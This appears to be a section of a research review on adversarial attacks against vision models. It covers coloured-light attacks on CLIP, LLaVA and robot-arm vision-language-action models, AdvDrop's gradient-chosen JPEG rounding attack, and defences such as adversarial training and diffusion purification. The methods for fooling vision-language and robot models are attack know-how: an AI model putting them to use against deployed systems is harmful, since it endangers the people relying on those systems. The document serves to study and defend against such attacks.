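When Zhao and colleagues simulated their triangle of coloured light, OpenAI's version of CLIP, a 2021 design, did worst, with accuracy falling from 93% to 11%. They also tested the altered pictures on models that write captions and answer questions, including LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, all from 2023 or early 2024. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly on clean pictures and 24% on attacked ones. They used GPT-4 only to mark the answers.

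For the physical test, the team cast the triangle using a flashlight and a coloured plastic sheet. They filmed household objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. One model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and others misclassified a backpack as a vase. These examples are selected successes, and the researchers give the share of misclassified frames for individual examples but no rate for all the objects they tried.

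The physical tests also reversed part of the simulated ranking. OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the four versions in simulation but among the harder ones to fool with real light, while EVA-CLIP went from the most resistant to among the easier ones. With so few examples this may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the fall from 93% to 11% as a prediction of results with a real flashlight.

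The robot evidence is stronger because it includes counted trials with real light. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) aimed a fixed coloured spotlight at the workspace of a robot arm. The arm ran on vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. It had to put a red ball into a black bin. SmolVLA, a small open model from 2025, succeeded in 67.5% of 40 trials under ordinary light but never succeeded under the spotlight. The success rate of π0.5, another 2025 model, fell from 77.5% to 25.0%.

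A spotlight changes much more of the scene than AdvLB's narrow beam. In simulation, randomly chosen spotlights cut SmolVLA's success rate on one set of tasks from 89.4% to 7.8%, and an optimised spotlight cut it to zero. Most of the damage to SmolVLA therefore came from unfamiliar lighting in general, not from the optimisation. OpenVLA, a larger model from 2024, also failed on most simulated tasks under optimised light.

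Watanabe and colleagues then retrained the models on pictures with altered colours, a defence similar to training ResNet50 with random beams. This raised SmolVLA's success under the spotlight from zero to 67.5%. But when the robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape, its success in ordinary light fell from 78.8% to 48.8%, mostly because the model had learned to ignore colour and grasped the wrong ball. Varying brightness and saturation but not hue avoided this, and SmolVLA then succeeded on the same task 95.0% of the time in ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same change helped π0.5 much less. Its success on that task in ordinary light was only 51.3%, and nearly all of its failures still came from grasping the wrong ball.

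## Removing image detail by computation

AdvDrop works entirely in software, rounding off the detail in a stored photograph until the classifier gets the label wrong. Duan and colleagues built it from the parts of JPEG, the common file format that shrinks photographs by discarding detail people barely notice. JPEG uses a standard table, fitted by its designers to human eyesight, to determine what is discarded. AdvDrop instead computes a table for each picture, using the classifier's gradients to find the rounding that pushes it furthest toward a wrong label.

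### Blocks, waves and rounding

The processing has four steps:

1. Cut the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shift the pixel values so that they centre on zero.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns. The 64 resulting numbers, called coefficients, give the strength of each pattern.
3. Divide each coefficient by its entry in the quantisation table, round the result to a whole number and multiply by the entry again.
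4. Reverse the cosine transform to turn the coefficients back into pixels.

For one colour in one block, the coefficient for the pattern with frequencies u and v is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ x(k, m) cos[(2k + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2m + 1)vπ/16]

where x(k, m) is the pixel value at row k and column m, the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 for frequency zero and 1 otherwise. Low frequencies hold broad shading, and high frequencies hold texture and fine edges. Steps 2 and 4 undo each other exactly, so only the rounding in step 3 loses anything.

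The table below applies ordinary rounding to three coefficients. A larger table entry means a coarser step.

| Original coefficient | Step of 1 | Step of 20 | Step of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

### The search for a harmful table

AdvDrop adjusts only the table, q. Every entry starts at 1, which leaves the picture almost untouched. The search then tries to

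minimise L(x′) over q, where x′ = D⁻¹(Q(D(x), q)) and every entry of q stays less than ε away from 1.

Here D is the cosine transform, Q is the rounding and D⁻¹ is the inverse transform. In an untargeted attack, L is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the true label, so minimising L lowers that confidence. In a targeted attack, L is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the chosen wrong label, so minimising L raises that confidence.

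Rounding makes this hard because its output changes in jumps. With a rounding step of 20, every coefficient between 30 and 50 becomes 40, and one just above 50 becomes 60. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so the search can't use it to tell whether a jump is near. Duan and colleagues therefore replaced each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, a method from earlier work on shrinking neural networks. They made the curves steeper as the attack went on, until the result almost matched true rounding. Each iteration of the search changes every table entry by one.

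Duan and colleagues do not specify whether all blocks in a picture share one table. They chose the cosine transform for its flexibility over "what and where information to drop", which suggests a separate table for each block. A picture 224 pixels square has 784 blocks, so separate tables for three colours would have 150,528 entries in total, the same as the number of pixel values that PGD can change. A shared table would have only 64 entries per colour, which would make high success rates much more surprising.

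### Success against undefended networks

With full access to ResNet50, AdvDrop succeeded on nearly all of the 2,000 test photographs.

| Limit ε on the table | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 97.20% | 99.45% | 99.95% |
| Untargeted success | 98.55% | 99.85% | 100.00% |

The targeted attack ran for up to 500 steps and the untargeted one for 50. If each entry starts at 1 and moves by one per step, as the paper describes, no entry can pass 51 in an untargeted run. The untargeted attack would then be the same with a limit of 60 as with a limit of 100, and the two results differ by only three pictures.

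Other groups have confirmed the high success rates. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, ran the published AdvDrop code on 1,000 pictures and four networks. Untargeted success was 96.8% on ResNet50 and between 96.9% and 97.2% on three newer designs. One of these, Swin, is a transformer, which classifies a picture by comparing patches across it, so the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

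In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), Zihan Chen, who did not work on AdvDrop, Wang and colleagues used a harder targeted test. Each attack had to produce the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. They describe AdvDrop as having "limited performance on targeted attacks", but in their own results it succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It also succeeded on 97.7% of pictures from CIFAR-10 and 90.7% from CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny pictures.

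### How visible the changes are

Duan and colleagues found that AdvDrop's pictures stayed closer to the originals than PGD's did, as measured by LPIPS. This score measures how differently a neural network responds to two pictures, and its designers calibrated it against human judgements. Unlike in Duan's earlier work on the camouflage attack, the researchers did not ask people to rate or label the pictures.

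Both reruns support the comparison on ImageNet. In Li and colleagues' test on ResNet50, AdvDrop had an LPIPS score of 0.0061, while PGD, limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel value, scored 0.0517. Lower scores mean less visible changes. Li and colleagues' own attack, AdvAD, scored 0.0005, so AdvDrop is no longer among the least visible methods.

The result reverses on the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues measured 0.4483 for AdvDrop and 0.0861 for PGD. These pictures are only 32 pixels square, so each 8-by-8 block covers a sixteenth of the image. Both groups also noticed block edges in AdvDrop's ImageNet pictures. Rounding can shift the average brightness of neighbouring blocks by different amounts, which leaves a faint grid.

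### Whether rounding is removal

AdvDrop's name and its contrast with PGD both depend on the idea that it only removes information. The file sizes partly support this. At ε = 100, AdvDrop's images took up 36.32% less storage than the originals on average, while PGD's took up more. Coarse rounding leaves fewer distinct values, which take less space to store.

Rounding removes fine distinctions between strengths, but it can strengthen a pattern as easily as weaken it. A coefficient of 37 becomes 40 at a step of 20, and one of 60 becomes 100 at a step of 100, which makes that wave pattern two thirds stronger than in the original photograph. At a step of 100, rounding can change a coefficient by up to 50, enough to add a ripple of about 12 levels on the 0-to-255 scale across the block.

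The targeted results are also hard to explain by removal alone. Deleting a goldfinch's features could easily stop a classifier from labelling the image "goldfinch", but there is no obvious reason it should produce one particular wrong label out of 999. More plausibly, the search finds steps whose rounding errors add up to a pattern the classifier associates with the target. In that case AdvDrop is more like PGD than its name suggests, although it builds its pattern under a different constraint.

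A version of AdvDrop that always rounded towards zero would help separate the two effects. It would turn 37 into 20 with a step of 20, so it could weaken wave patterns but never strengthen them. Duan and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Losing detail without an attack

The paper's other experiments test how well ResNet50 classifies images when the removed detail isn't chosen to mislead it. Duan and colleagues reduced the number of colour levels in clean pictures from the usual 256 per colour (8 bits) and, separately, removed whole bands of frequencies.

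| Change to the clean pictures | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 bits per colour (64 levels) | 99.9% |
| 4 bits per colour (16 levels) | 93.5% |
| 2 bits per colour (4 levels) | 11.1% |
| High frequencies removed | 86.5% |
| Middle frequencies removed | 84.4% |
| Low frequencies removed | 30.0% |

ResNet50 still recognised more than five in six pictures after all their high frequencies were removed. AdvDrop tends to remove more high-frequency than low-frequency detail, yet it fools the network almost every time. AdvDrop's success therefore cannot be explained by the amount of fine detail it removes.

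Ordinary JPEG compression is a closer comparison because it uses the same blocks and the same kind of table as AdvDrop. At a quality setting of 30, standard JPEG software rounds brightness in steps of about 17 to 200, nearly all of them coarser than AdvDrop's at ε = 20. The defence tests below suggest that this compression makes ResNet50 misclassify at most about a fifth of clean pictures, whereas AdvDrop's finer rounding made it misclassify 98.55%.

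Duan and colleagues also ran AdvDrop with plain rounding in place of the smooth ramps, and its success rate fell from 97.20% to 5.00%. A different smooth approximation, from earlier work on attacks that survive JPEG, reached 65.20%. With plain rounding the search has poor guidance about which table entries to change, so this result too suggests that the harm comes from choosing the table carefully. But the ramps only "almost" become true rounding, and the researchers don't report whether the pictures still fool the network after exact rounding.

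Together these results support the claim that ResNet50 tolerates losing a good deal of detail but fails when an attacker uses its gradients to choose which detail to remove. This is narrower than the paper's opening question of whether networks fail on images "only losing a little information". With AdvLB's fixed beams, by contrast, the most effective colour fooled ResNet50 on about half the photographs without any search.

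Duan and colleagues also mapped where AdvDrop removed detail and which parts of the picture the classifier relied on. These areas overlapped only partly. For a picture of a penguin, the classifier relied mainly on the head, but AdvDrop removed detail mostly from the textured body. The paper gives a few examples but doesn't measure the overlap across the test set.

### The 2021 defence tests

Duan and colleagues expected AdvDrop to withstand filters that clean a picture before it reaches the classifier. They tested four such filters and one adversarially trained network. The table compares AdvDrop with PGD and with C&W, an older attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for the smallest change needed to make the model misclassify a picture.

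| Defence | AdvDrop | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Adversarial training | 44.5% | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Median filter | 95.35% | 90.65% | 88.8% |
| Colour cut to 6 bits | 82.6% | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| JPEG at quality 30 | 80.0% | 62.5% | 21.7% |
| Pixel deflection (moves random pixels, then smooths) | 95.65% | 85.1% | 12.6% |

AdvDrop had the highest success rate under every defence. But the table has no figures for clean pictures, and a defence that damages clean pictures will make any attack look more successful.

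The paper also reports that cutting clean pictures to 6 bits caused errors on only 0.1% of them, so nearly all of AdvDrop's 82.6% success rate under that defence is due to the attack. For JPEG and pixel deflection, the C&W results give a rough upper limit on such errors. C&W changes pictures so little that they are nearly clean, which suggests that the defences alone cause errors on no more than about 22% of clean pictures for JPEG and 13% for pixel deflection. AdvDrop's success rates against both defences were far higher.

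AdvDrop's 95.35% success rate against the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, is weak evidence that the attack resists filtering. C&W succeeded more often with this defence than without it, 88.8% against 84.3%, so the filter, or the way the researchers applied it, must have ruined many pictures by itself.

The comparison with other attacks is also uneven, because AdvDrop ran at its loosest limit, ε = 100, while PGD had a limit of 4 steps in 255. When Chen and colleagues gave PGD a limit of 8, its pictures survived defences better than those of subtler attacks, but the changes were more visible. A fair test would match the attacks on visible distortion before comparing how well their pictures survive defences.

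C&W may have been badly tuned as well. In the AdvDrop study, it failed on almost 16% of pictures against a network with no defence. In *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), a carefully tuned C&W fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet network on 98.5% of pictures. *DASH* also describes AdvDrop but reports no result for it.

Besides missing detail, AdvDrop's similarity to JPEG could also explain its strong result against JPEG compression. Both methods use 8-by-8 blocks and round the same kind of coefficients. If AdvDrop has changed a coefficient from 37 to 40, JPEG with a step of 10 leaves it at 40. PGD spreads faint noise over many small coefficients, which JPEG is more likely to round to zero. Shifting the picture by a few pixels before compressing it would misalign the two methods' blocks and show how much the similarity matters.

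### What adversarial training does against AdvDrop

Adversarial training appears to be the best defence in the 2021 table, cutting AdvDrop's success rate to 44.5%. The six other attacks in the full comparison all had success rates between 41.6% and 43.0%. Such different attacks would be unlikely to score so similarly by chance. Probably the network already misclassified many of these pictures without any attack, and the attacks caused few additional mistakes.

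Adversarially trained networks misclassify many clean pictures. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, measured 63.86% clean accuracy for a comparable adversarially trained ResNet50, against 75.78% for an ordinary one. At those accuracies, the adversarially trained network must fail on at least about 16% of the pictures that the ordinary one classifies correctly. Duan and colleagues took their network from a public library and do not give its clean accuracy, so it is unknown exactly how much of the 44.5% comes from mistakes the network would also make on clean pictures.

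To save computation, they also made the attacked pictures against the undefended ResNet50 and then tested them on the adversarially trained one. AdvDrop's pictures transfer poorly between networks. When Li and colleagues made them against ResNet50, the pictures fooled three other ordinary networks 16% to 23% of the time, compared with 36% to 41% for PGD. The 2021 test is therefore weak evidence of how the defended network would perform against an attacker who can compute its gradients.

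Li and colleagues tested that stronger attacker. AdvDrop succeeded 72.4% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet50 and 93.7% against an adversarially trained Inception v3, but only 31.2% against Swin and 37.3% against ConvNeXt, two newer networks. These figures also lack a control with unaltered pictures. They suggest that adversarial training protects ResNet50 much less than the 2021 table implies, and that some newer networks resist the attack considerably better.

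Mao, Chen and Duan worked on a defence called discrete adversarial training in 2022. It encodes each training picture as a grid of entries from a learned codebook of 16,384 visual patterns. It then swaps about 4% of the entries, on average, to increase the classifier's error, and trains on the decoded picture. ResNet50's clean accuracy was 76.52% with this training and 76.13% without it, and its accuracy against a one-step attack related to PGD rose from about 12% to 31%. The team also used AdvDrop as a test attack, at limits of 10, 15 and 20, much tighter than the limit of 100 in the 2021 defence tests.

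### Putting detail back

A defence that generates new detail might work better against AdvDrop than a filter would. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn noise into realistic pictures. In diffusion-based purification, the defender adds random noise to a suspicious picture to mask small changes. The model then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail before classification.

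Li and colleagues found that this cut AdvDrop's success against an ordinary ResNet50 from 96.8% to 37.1%. Three other subtle attacks succeeded less often, at 11.0% to 31.2%, which fits the original claim that AdvDrop is unusually hard to clean away. Part of the 37.1% probably comes from errors the purifier itself causes. Amerehi and Healy found that purification lowered ResNet50's accuracy on unattacked images from 76.69% to 70.08%.

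They did not run AdvDrop, but one of their attacks resembles it because it changes the strength of individual frequencies. This attack reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 12.96%, and purification brought it back to 67.06%, close to the 70.08% for purified clean pictures. However, the attack could adjust frequencies smoothly, while AdvDrop has to round them.

Li and colleagues also tested a defence on clean pictures, a control that the 2021 defence table lacks. The defence was random smoothing, which adds noise to 100 copies of a picture and combines the classifier's answers. With the lightest noise, the classifier got 25.2% of AdvDrop's pictures and 17.3% of clean pictures wrong. With the heaviest noise, it got 48.7% and 46.8% wrong, so almost all the errors came from the defence.

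A purifier is also easier to beat when the attacker can prepare for it. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers against PGD attacks that took the purification into account. ResNet50 with an earlier purifier kept between 41% and 48% accuracy, depending on how much noise the purifier added. Their own purifier kept 59.77%, compared with 71.88% on clean pictures. An AdvDrop attacker who could compute gradients through the purifier would probably do better than 37.1%.

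The newer purifier, by Pei and colleagues, keeps low-frequency information from the attacked picture because the attacks they studied did most of their damage at high frequencies. AdvDrop also favours high frequencies, but it can round low ones too, and the purifier might let those changes through. The main experiments by Pei and colleagues do not test this, because they use PGD and other attacks that add a pattern.
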